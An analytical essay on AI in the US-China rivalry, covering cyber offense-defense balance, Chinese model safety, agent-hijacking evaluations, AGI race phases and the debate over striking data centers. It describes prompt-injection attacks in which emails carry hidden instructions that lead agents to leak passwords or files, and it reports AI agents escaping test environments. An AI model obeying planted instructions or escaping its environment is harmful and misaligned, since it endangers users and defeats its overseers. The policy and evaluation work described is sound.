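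AI may not give attackers an advantage. Withers says he gives that possibility more space because it would be so disruptive, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger. CNAS's *Caleb Withers on the Cybersecurity Frontier in the Age of AI* (2025), the notice for a podcast interview, refers without this qualification to frontier models shifting the balance toward attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer, with AI helping attackers in some respects, hindering them in others, and leaving some things unchanged.

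### Why the transition is dangerous

Even if AI eventually favors defenders, the transition could be worse than the period before it. Withers draws on political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's "capability-vulnerability paradox," in which a technology that makes a country more effective can also become its weak point. An organization may be most vulnerable while it is adopting a new system and its staff are still changing their procedures and habits. A weaker country might therefore attack before a stronger rival finishes the transition. The stronger country, knowing it is exposed, might strike first.

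Software updates pose the same problem on a smaller scale. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn how to exploit the flaw. This has typically taken them days or weeks, which gives careful organizations time to test the update before installing it. AI could shrink that time drastically. Defenders would then have to install updates automatically, and a bad update can do as much harm as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

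Much of the danger comes from ordinary software flaws. In 2007 the nonprofit MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" flaws that any competent developer should catch, and most of them are still on its list of the most stubborn weaknesses. Even a modest improvement in AI hacking would let attackers exploit such flaws at scale. Withers therefore puts ordinary security first among his recommendations. He wants the US government to buy safer software and hold suppliers more accountable for failures. He also wants it to fund the research that helps defenders most, such as AI tools that prove mathematically that a program is free of certain kinds of flaw, and to pay for the upkeep of volunteer-run free software that much of the internet depends on.

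Developers can also influence the transition by deciding who gets a powerful model first. Withers suggests a phased release, in which a developer first uses the model to find flaws in the most critical software, so that the software's owners can fix them before everyone else gets access. Developers would face strong commercial pressure against such a delay. He says that OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR only six days to test one of its models in 2024, and that other companies published their models' safety documents weeks or months after release.

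### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, seven months after *Tipping the Scales*, Anthropic tried something close to a phased release. It restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their software.

A company's claim that its product is too powerful to sell invites some suspicion. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. On the earlier trend, models would have reached a similar ability to exploit flaws by about November 2026.

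The difference between finding and exploiting a flaw matters for Withers's question. Defenders benefit mainly from finding flaws, because they can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. Attackers also have to exploit the flaws, though they can use ones that others have already found and published. If Mythos Preview improved exploitation more than discovery, it increased the danger mostly for organizations that are slow to install updates. Project Glasswing could help its members find and rank their flaws, but a fix doesn't protect customers until they install it.

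Selected defenders had a head start of about two months. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. After that, much depended on safeguards of a kind that Withers had considered unreliable the year before.

He had also asked whether a stronger model finds all the flaws that a weaker one would, which matters for every program of this sort. If it does, a search with the best model available leaves little for rivals with weaker models to discover. Among human security researchers, less experienced ones sometimes spot flaws that the best have missed. If the same is true of AI models, software that has been through Project Glasswing could still contain flaws that another developer's model could find. Withers estimated that foreign and open-weight models were only months behind the leading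 American ones.

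## China as the source of a catastrophe

Bill Drexel has argued since 2023 that an AI catastrophe is especially likely to start in China. In April 2022, a commentary (CNAS 2022) had urged both Washington and Beijing to act against AI accidents, because laboratories in both countries were unveiling powerful systems built on a fragile technology. Drexel made his claim in three publications over the next three years, and the advice he drew from it changed.

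### How the claim developed

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article by Drexel and his CNAS colleague Hannah Kelley, opened with the Chernobyl disaster. While the superpowers worried about nuclear war, bad design and operator error caused the era's worst nuclear catastrophe at an obscure Soviet power plant, and the authorities' handling of it made it worse. Drexel and Kelley feared that people worried about AI weapons would likewise overlook accidents by ordinary engineers, a danger they considered "most severe in China". They conceded that China's AI drive had not yet caused a crisis and that the United States, as the leader in new capabilities, also faced a high risk of damaging failures.

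Drexel and Withers published *Catalyzing Crisis* a year later. In the report's summary on the CNAS website, they describe the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating from China as perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject. They gave no figure for this likelihood, and they acknowledged some recent signs of concern about AI safety in China. They advised planning for catastrophes that start abroad.

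In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (April 2025), Drexel turns the claim into an argument for competing harder. He considers three ways the United States and China affect catastrophic risk: diplomatic agreements, industry forums and each country's safety culture. He judges China's safety culture "likely the greatest risk vector", despite the government's regulations. He concludes that spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own may do more good than limited safety agreements. He also wants American diplomats to talk less about risk, because developing countries suspect that safety rules would hold them back. Yet he rates the potential for US-China cooperation on catastrophic risks as "medium-low", higher than in the three other areas he examines.

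This advice is hard to reconcile with Drexel and Withers's original argument that countries which see themselves as slightly behind take the greatest risks to catch up. If so, an American push to extend its lead could make Beijing more reckless. Drexel answers that near-equality with an uncooperative China would be worse, because it would probably set off a race to the bottom. It might also help if China fell so far behind that it couldn't build the most dangerous systems. *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, a newsletter piece that followed the 2023 article, suggests that restricting China's access to chips may make an AI disaster less likely. But nobody has shown how far behind a country must be before its haste stops being dangerous.

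*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* cites the 2023 article among works that treat rapid adoption of AI as a marker of American advantage over China, and blames that belief for weaker safety standards. The criticism fits *Promethean Rivalry* better than the 2023 article, in which Drexel and Kelley urged American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work.

### Haste, mismanagement and censorship

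The argument has three premises, and Drexel and Kelley support each with cases from Chinese history.

Drexel and Kelley begin with China's haste to develop AI. Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and spends tens of billions of dollars a year on it. China's earlier attempts to speed up progress ended badly. In the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to collectivize farms and force up steel production, an estimated 30 million people starved between 1959 and 1961. In the 1990s China rushed into the commercial satellite-launch business, and in 1996 a rocket crashed into a Chinese town, killing an unknown number of people. Drexel and Kelley also mention the scientist He Jiankui, who secretly edited the genes of human embryos. He received praise in China at first, and the government turned against him only after an international outcry.

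Their next premise is that the Communist Party mismanages crises. Officials risk their careers by reporting bad news, so they tend to hide it until the problem is out of control. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed reports of contaminated blood for years, and at least one million people contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving transfusions. The government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months. SARS infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. China then invested $850 million in public health systems designed to prevent another cover-up. But when COVID-19 emerged, the government took weeks after the first recorded case in December 2019 to admit, on January 20, 2020, that the virus spread between people. By then, seven million people had left Wuhan.

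Drexel and Kelley's remaining premise is that censorship produces "disaster amnesia". Scandals over toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and a high-speed train collision near Wenzhou in 2011 led to scapegoating and promises of reform, but did little for public safety. The authorities buried the train wreckage. People who rarely hear about accidents can't demand better safeguards, and Drexel and Kelley think this helps explain why the Chinese public is so optimistic about technology. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents expected AI's benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

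### Do these cases tell us anything about AI?

An AI catastrophe requires an accident that then grows out of control, and most of the cases concern what happens after something has gone wrong. The HIV, SARS and COVID cases are good evidence that an accident in China is more likely to grow, because officials concealed early warnings that could have saved lives. They provide almost no evidence about whether a Chinese laboratory is more likely to have an accident. They are also not specific to AI, and would support an equally strong claim about Chinese chemical plants or railways.

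Whether China is the more likely source of a catastrophe depends on how many serious AI accidents happen there, as well as on how likely each one is to grow into a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that American developers have ten serious accidents in a decade, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, and that Chinese developers have three, each with a 6 percent chance, because fewer of the most advanced systems are Chinese. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.20 from the United States and 0.18 from China. With four Chinese accidents, China's figure would be 0.24, making it the more likely source. Drexel's historical cases help estimate the chance that a Chinese accident becomes a catastrophe, but not the number of accidents.

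How much harm secrecy does also depends on the type of accident. An epidemic starts in one place and spreads over weeks, so every day of concealment matters, while a market crash or a blackout is obvious within minutes, whatever the censors do. Drexel's argument is strongest for AI accidents that spread unnoticed, as an epidemic can, such as an agent copying itself from one computer to another or a flaw in a popular model that its developer has found but not disclosed.

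The cases of haste are more relevant to where accidents begin, but some are better comparisons to AI than others. The 1996 rocket crash involved a complex technology and commercial pressure, much as AI does. The Great Leap Forward was a political campaign with little resemblance to software development. Drexel and Kelley also don't compare China's record with a count of similar failures in other countries, so they can't show that its rate of accidents is higher. The incidents they cite as warnings about AI (the 2010 flash crash, the computer-designed chemical weapons and NotPetya) all started outside China.

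Censorship could also make accidents more frequent, since engineers who never hear about a failure may repeat it. This is the strongest link between China's history and the chance of an AI accident there. The Ipsos survey adds little evidence for this link because it polled the general public rather than the people who build AI systems.

### Chinese developers in *Red Lines*

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) provides more recent evidence about how carefully Chinese developers work, though it mainly covers how the Chinese government could use AI deliberately and what might happen as Chinese models spread around the world. Its topics include cyberattacks, surveillance, espionage and economic dependence. Remler largely leaves uncontrolled AI behavior to other researchers, since it may not be specific to Chinese systems.

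Remler identifies seven leading Chinese developers based on their models' intelligence, practical value and technical design. His main text lists Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, but his summary replaces ByteDance with Baidu. He estimates that Chinese systems have trailed the best American ones by 3 to 12 months over the past two years. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the lag at about eight months. Competition among seven developers also strengthens Drexel's premise about haste, since each has a reason to cut corners.

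*Red Lines* contains some evidence that they do. Remler found no technical paper on a Chinese model that mentions testing for biological risks. Tencent's models refused to answer 98 percent of one set of questions about harmful uses of biology, but later releases refused only 6 percent. The refusal rate for ByteDance's models fell from 96 to 7 percent. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the problem, and Remler concludes that developers patch their safety measures to match published scores instead of building them in. That criticism seems fair, but the recovery also means that bad publicity quickly changed Chinese companies' behavior, which is not what one would expect from disaster amnesia.

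### The test behind the "12 times" figure

*Red Lines* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The figure comes from a test of *agent hijacking* that CAISI published in September 2025. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize the day's emails, and one of those emails might contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. In earlier tests of this kind, CAISI used hidden text that instructed agents to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or to email a link that an attacker could control to everyone the user was due to meet.

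NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The figure of 12 is an average that compares R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, with the American frontier models in the test. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials, all in a simulated environment. CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the results don't describe DeepSeek's own online service.

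The figure therefore measures how easily an outsider can take over an agent. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's agents cause accidents on their own, or that the Chinese government controls them. It still matters for safety because an agent that follows instructions in any email it reads could do a lot of damage in a bank or a power company.

A ratio also leaves out how often the attacks succeed. If they succeed 1 percent of the time against American agents, 12 times as often is 12 percent, but if they succeed 6 percent of the time, it is 72 percent. Remler cites another test in which similar attacks succeeded almost 77 percent of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 27 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview, a ratio of only about three. No developer has solved the problem. In a 2026 exercise, CAISI found that at least one hijacking attack succeeded against each of 13 frontier models.

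Shortly after *Red Lines* appeared, a newer Chinese model did much better on a similar test. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The test hid publicly available attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against an automated system that kept generating new attacks, though not as long as closed American models. One Chinese company had thus largely fixed the weakness to known attacks about a year after R1-0528 came out.

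GLM-5.2's other safeguards were weaker. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

### Judging risk in absolute terms

Remler argues that Washington should focus on what China's AI systems can do rather than how far behind they are. If a Chinese model can run a cyberattack from start to finish, Americans are in danger even if an American model can do it better. Rankings also mislead policymakers, who may relax when the gap widens and despair when it narrows. Remler would instead set capability thresholds, so that officials could judge a policy by whether it delays, for example, a certain kind of autonomous hacking until after 2028.

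This is sensible advice for defense planning, and GLM-5.2 is a good example of why. CAISI rated its hacking skills level with those of an American model released only four months earlier. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it where no company can monitor its use.

This approach can't establish whether China is the most likely source of a catastrophe, though, because that requires comparing China with other possible sources. Remler's own headline figure of "12 times" is relative. Nor does he apply his standard to both China and the United States. He complains that Western researchers' focus on American models has inflated the apparent danger of technology "built under the rule of law", but judged by what they can do, the best American systems are more dangerous if they escape control or someone steals them.

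Remler makes six recommendations:

- The Department of Commerce should publish a security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Congress should give CAISI at least $10 million to $20 million a year for this work.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency should issue warnings about Chinese AI systems and set up a center where American companies can share information about AI threats.
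- Commerce should write security-testing guidelines for American companies that host models from adversary countries, including publication of the results before they offer a model.
- The Department of Energy should test Chinese systems in secret at the national laboratories, for example on military planning and biological weapons design.
- The State Department should hold monthly meetings with nine close allies to share information and act together against Chinese developers. If the group has no measurable results within a year, it should disband.
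- Commerce should report on China's AI industry twice a year.

CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, so meeting the 72-hour deadline would require a big change. The proposals would give the government a much better picture of the models that Chinese companies publish, but would do less about an accident inside a Chinese laboratory with a model that nobody outside has seen. Drexel and Kelley had proposed watching advanced laboratories around the world for safety problems, much as the United States has monitored Chinese biological laboratories and nuclear reactors, and drawing up plans for accidents that cross borders. *Red Lines* includes no equivalent proposal. Remler calls advocates of safety cooperation with Beijing "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses the subject, but without some contact with Chinese officials, Washington might learn of an accident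 only when its effects reached the United States.

### China's own safety rules

In some respects, China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does. Developers must register AI products offered to the public, submit documentation and pass a security assessment before launch. Rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Remler describes these requirements as an instrument of political control, not safety in the Western sense. Drexel and Kelley said much the same in 2023 in reply to people who pointed to China's regulations.

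That reply is only partly right, because although a censor's test won't reveal whether a model helps with a pathogen, Remler himself mentions that Chinese regulations nominally require guardrails against biological misuse. He objects that developers ignore them, and notes that several Chinese companies have signed international commitments on biological weapons but put few if any safeguards in place. The problem he describes is weak enforcement. Enforcement would need a registry and the power to inspect models, and the regulators already have both.

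Chinese attitudes have changed as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community viewed and discussed safety. In February 2025, China launched its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) thought its prospects would depend on how it coped with substantial domestic challenges and rising tension with other countries. China's national emergency plan, issued the same month, also mentions AI safety. The plan gives officials a reason to prepare, but China had also invested in systems to prevent another SARS cover-up, and local officials still have the same reasons to hide bad news.

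China's AI policy may also swing back. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that it alternates between control and growth, depending on how Beijing sees its technology and economy compared with those of other countries. This gives some support to Drexel's worry about haste, since a government that feels behind has more reason to relax its rules.

In June 2026, a deputy director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank, warned of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI, the same comparison Drexel and Kelley use. Writing in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the deputy director called for standardized safety reports on powerful models, third-party evaluation, spot checks by regulators and compulsory filing of major models, with stricter limits on those that could help with biological weapons. The commentary is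 evidence that people close to the Chinese state take the danger seriously and consider the existing rules inadequate. The deputy director also warned that AI safety must not become a new technical barrier. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a Beijing university, similarly argues that defining AI risk has become an area of international competition. That is a reason for some caution about claims from either country that the other's AI is the dangerous kind.

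### The American incidents of 2026

The best-documented serious incidents with AI agents in 2026 were the escapes from test environments that four American companies disclosed that summer. Advisor Perspectives' *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2026), an August opinion article prompted by one of these escapes, described the United States and China as putting speed before safety in a race that neither would slow.

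These incidents show that openness and the rule of law are not enough to keep a laboratory's agents under control. They also count against any claim that haste is mainly a Chinese problem. They don't refute Drexel's claim about catastrophes, since none of them became one. The companies also told the public what had happened, and Drexel would expect a Chinese company to disclose less.

The lack of comparable Chinese reports is strong evidence that no such incidents happened only if incidents were likely to become public. Suppose Chinese laboratories also had four serious incidents. If each had an 80 percent chance of becoming known, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about one in 600. If each had a 20 percent chance, it would be 41 percent, and the lack of reports would mean little. The lack of reports isn't evidence of a cover-up either. If Drexel's supporters count reported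 incidents as proof of danger and a lack of reports as proof of censorship, no evidence could count against their claim.

Some incidents would be hard to hide. If an agent broke into a foreign company's computers, the victim could report it regardless of Chinese censorship. Researchers abroad can also download Chinese open-weight models and test whether they try to escape. But they can't see accidents that stay inside a Chinese laboratory, and other developers could learn the most from those near misses.

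The American incidents may also have come first because American models were ahead. If Chinese models trail by about eight months, they will match the American models of July 2026 around March 2027, or later if the agents that escaped were more capable than any model on sale. Comparing the two countries will be fairer then, because Chinese developers will be running agents with similar abilities.

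## A US-China contest over artificial general intelligence

Chinese models trail American ones by months, and how much that gap matters depends on what the leader stands to gain. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes considers what would happen if the two countries were competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He warns that pursuing it could raise the risk of military conflict or disaster in several ways.

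Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and makes no forecast. This lets him skip the dispute about dates, and a reader who thinks AGI is decades away can still check whether his conclusions follow. But officials can't learn from the report how much attention AGI deserves compared with, say, a crisis over Taiwan, because he doesn't estimate how likely AGI is.

Stokes's central claim is that AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. A government would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and he thinks this might sometimes prove unworkable.

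### Whether China is trying to build AGI

Stokes interprets Chinese policy through four "lenses" and concludes that it may be best understood as a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes a system in which the state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba are supposed to turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

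The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, took nearly the opposite view in May 2025, describing Chinese policymakers as far more concerned with spreading AI through the economy in the near term (AEI 2025). Its article began with a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked from the audience at a CNAS event. He wanted to know why the race had not been more destabilizing, since a Chinese leader who believed what American laboratories say about AI should find even a slim American lead nearly intolerable. Beijing's calm is easy to explain if it doesn't expect AGI to decide the rivalry.

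China may also be pursuing AGI by a different route. CSET describes a project in Wuhan, planned for nationwide rollout, that tests "embodied" AI, which supplements large models with agents that interact with natural environments. Scientists in Beijing had proposed this approach by 2021 as an alternative way to achieve AGI. China-US Focus notes that China's strategy documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI, and The Wire China calls the story of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading.

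The two sides disagree partly because they use different evidence. A chief executive's statements show a company's ambitions, and he may be speaking partly to investors. Official documents show what the government is prepared to say in public, which may leave out its more ambitious plans. The Wuhan project may be the most important evidence for American planners, because anyone who judges China's progress by the usual signs, such as its supply of advanced chips, could miss a breakthrough that came from robots. Stokes allows for this, and cites China's advances in robotics when he writes that the country could make a "surprise technological breakthrough".

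### Five ways AGI could shift power

Stokes names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, military capability, misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. He also proposes limits on these mechanisms, because he thinks the debate is often unrealistic. The most general limit is that capabilities are hard to turn into power, and this affects each mechanism differently.

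AGI could raise **economic growth** and productive capacity, but the work it can't speed up would limit the gains. Suppose AGI makes 40 percent of an economy's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 64, so output per hour rises by about 56 percent. Even if that 40 percent took no time at all, output per hour would rise by only two-thirds. Growth also builds power slowly. If one country grows 5 percent a year and its rival grows 2 percent, the first country's economy grows by about 34 percent relative to the rival's in ten years. That may be enough time for the rival to build or copy AGI itself.

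A country with AGI could also consolidate its influence over the **global information environment**, for instance through assistants that billions of people consult every day. But foreigners would first have to choose its products, and they care about price as well as quality. In a September 2026 CNAS digest, the center's researcher Vivek Chilukuri says that Chinese open-weight models are gaining users worldwide. These models are free and customizable, unlike the closed models of the leading American companies. China could therefore take influence from the United States even if only the United States had AGI. Stokes wants Washington to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, without unnecessarily constraining their choices.

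Military capability would depend on much besides AI. An AGI might design a better missile in a day, but an army would still need factories, test ranges and trained crews before it could use the missile. Cyber operations avoid most of these delays, so AGI could change the military balance in cyberspace first. Nuclear weapons would also limit a state with AGI, which would risk retaliation if a single enemy submarine survived its first strike.

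Misalignment or loss of control is the mechanism most likely to hurt the country that gets AGI first, and it weakens the usual argument for racing. People who put winning the race above almost everything else generally assume that AGI could overcome a great power's armed forces. If it could, a state that lost control of its own AGI would be in as much danger as the rival it had hoped to beat. Slow adoption limits the benefits of AGI, but it would also limit this danger, because a misaligned system can do less harm if few institutions depend on it.

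The political effects of AGI could also hurt the country that adopts it fastest. If AGI put millions of people out of work within a few years, their government might be too busy with unrest at home to exploit its lead abroad. Stokes therefore recommends programs to cushion AGI's effects on society in the United States and elsewhere.

Faster economic growth would take years to matter, while a successful cyberattack or a loss of control could do damage within days. A government that feared its rival's growth would have time to respond peacefully, but one that expected AGI to disable its armed forces overnight might believe it had to act first.

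### The four phases

Stokes divides progress toward AGI into four phases according to how close each country is, because the choices and risks change from one phase to the next.

In the first phase, both countries are pursuing AGI. Washington has to decide how much to stake on AGI and how much on AI that is useful now. Stokes recommends a balance, which makes sense because a country that bets everything on AGI would lose badly if AGI came late. Stokes also wants to keep American resources and technology from helping Chinese AI, but President Trump has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Janet Egan and James Sanders argue that this decision threatens a key American advantage, according to CNAS. Egan and Michelle Nie would also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, which would limit China's own chip production for years. Such controls may slow China, but they may also convince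 Beijing that Washington wants to keep it behind permanently.

In the second phase, **one country is close to building AGI**. This could be the most dangerous phase, because the country that is behind can still stop its rival but may fear that it soon won't be able to. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with Perry World House, discusses whether the ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous one. The leader can finish without interference only if its rival doesn't understand what is at stake, doesn't know about the project, or still expects to catch up. Large data centers are hard to hide, so a leader would be unwise to rely on secrecy. It might instead cut its safety tests short to finish before its rival could act.

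In the third phase, **one country has AGI and the other does not**. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The laggard could also steal the technology, and he recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. He considers this legally and normatively justified because of China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property, but notes that US intelligence agencies have for decades not been organized to collect technological secrets. The leader would not know how long its advantage would last, and might rush to deploy AGI before it was ready.

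In the fourth phase, **both countries have AGI**. They would compete to make better use of it and to get other countries to adopt their systems. Both would also want to keep AGI away from terrorists and prevent the machine-speed accidents that Horowitz and Scharre described. Each would risk losing control of its own system and would be exposed to the other's mistakes, even though this phase might look stable because neither could hope to be the only one with AGI.

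### If nobody can tell when AGI arrives

A government can use these phases to guide its decisions only if it knows which phase it is in. Stokes acknowledges that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable.

If AI reached human level in programming one year and in running a factory several years later, there would be no single day on which it became general. Even if there were such a day, outsiders might not observe it, because a developer could keep its best model private. A rival's spies might learn how much electricity the developer's data center used and still not know what the model could do.

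The two governments could then believe they were in different phases. Chinese leaders might think both countries were still years away from AGI, while American officials, misled by an intercepted boast from a Chinese laboratory, thought China was about to achieve it. If the Americans sabotaged the laboratory in what they believed were the last days before AGI, the Chinese would see it as an unprovoked attack.

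Better intelligence would help less than one might expect. Suppose, using invented figures, that China has a 5 percent chance of being on the cusp of AGI in a given year, and that American analysts would detect this 80 percent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when China was not close. The chance that a warning is correct would then be (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 30 percent.

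The definition of AGI can also change what officials want to do. RAND's Two Moonshots exercises asked players how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that the recommendations depended on how much time players thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

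Stokes recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems against key thresholds. Measuring particular abilities is more practical than waiting for a moment when AGI arrives, and Remler proposed similar thresholds for Chinese models. But if crossing a threshold would trigger an attack, China would have a strong reason to hide its models' abilities.

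### The dispute over strikes on data centers

*Superpowers and AGI* made headlines a week after publication because of one option it discusses. The press coverage mixed what Stokes had written with what he had said at an event and other people's interpretations.

The report's summary recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how to keep China from building AGI, but it does not mention bombing. In the body of the report, Stokes asks the government to consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" (physically destructive) measures, including strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before the system exists. He says conventional munitions would be enough to bomb a data center, but doing so would cross a major threshold in US-China relations. The government would also have to weigh the risk of a general war. According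 to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked out what the science meant for policy. His call for agencies to start preparing went further than the summary, which asks for an exercise.

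The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered the report and the event the next day. It wrote that Stokes wanted the United States to start preparing for scenarios that required extreme measures, including strikes. This was broadly accurate, though it emphasized the most extreme option in a report that discusses much else. The newspaper also quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, who called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers based on how China might or might not use them in the future.

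Later accounts were less careful. Wilkins, writing for Futurism the same day, joked that Stokes wanted to flatten the competition by bombing it, and presented one of his remarks from the event as a passage from the report. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, presented the option as a proposal by CNAS as a whole, although CNAS takes no institutional positions. A week later, the headline of Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026) attributed that instruction to Stokes.

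The headline of a Chinese-language article, 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), likewise says that an American think tank "proposes" military strikes. The text is more careful. It concedes that a think tank's report is not US government policy, but complains that discussing such strikes openly still poisons the atmosphere. The concern is reasonable, since CNAS staff have often worked in government and Chinese officials can't be sure how much influence they have.

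Stokes advised the United States to prepare to decide whether to bomb Chinese data centers. This is a serious recommendation, even though he did not advise bombing them. CNAS's digest, published the day before the event, contained no hint of this and described the report as a study of the choices and risks facing both sides.

### The argument for preventive action

A preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that may develop later, whereas a preemptive strike responds to an attack that seems imminent. Bombing an unfinished AI project would be preventive, because building AGI is not an attack.

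The best-known argument that countries would sabotage each other's AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that if one country were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would feel threatened whether or not it could control the AI. This is because a country that kept control could dominate them, while a loss of control could endanger everyone.

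Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also thought AI projects were fairly easy to sabotage. A rival could secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data center. Every country would know this, so none would dare to seek sole control. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep this standoff stable, they wanted governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, give each other some view into their data centers, and build them far from cities.

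*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, separates a descriptive claim from a normative one in this proposal. The descriptive claim predicts that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence by itself. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under that threat, so people should try to bring this about. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. The descriptive claim looks weak so far, since American companies have kept building more capable models. Perhaps Chinese leaders don't consider the threat serious enough yet, which would fit AEI's answer to Krejsa.

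Stokes discusses how the United States might use strikes to stop China, but the logic of MAIM applies to both countries. As long as American companies are ahead, their data centers are the more obvious targets, and the IAPS analysis assumes for simplicity that China would carry out the sabotage. If Washington established that a lead in AI justifies an attack, Beijing could be the first to use that argument.

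### The argument against it

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as a hyperactive form of mutual assured destruction, with a relentless danger of preemptive action. A country relying on nuclear deterrence can wait until its rival attacks and then retaliate, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival reaches AGI, so it must keep judging how close the rival is. That judgment is especially unreliable if nobody can observe when AGI arrives.

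In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND blame the danger on the expectation that the first country to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, because a country whose AI industry can survive an attack is a less tempting target. Their approach to stability is almost the opposite of MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain easy to disable.

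Resilience is hard to achieve when computing is concentrated in a few places. Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, warns that much of a country's economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen huge data centers. It adds that most American and Chinese data centers will be on home territory, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

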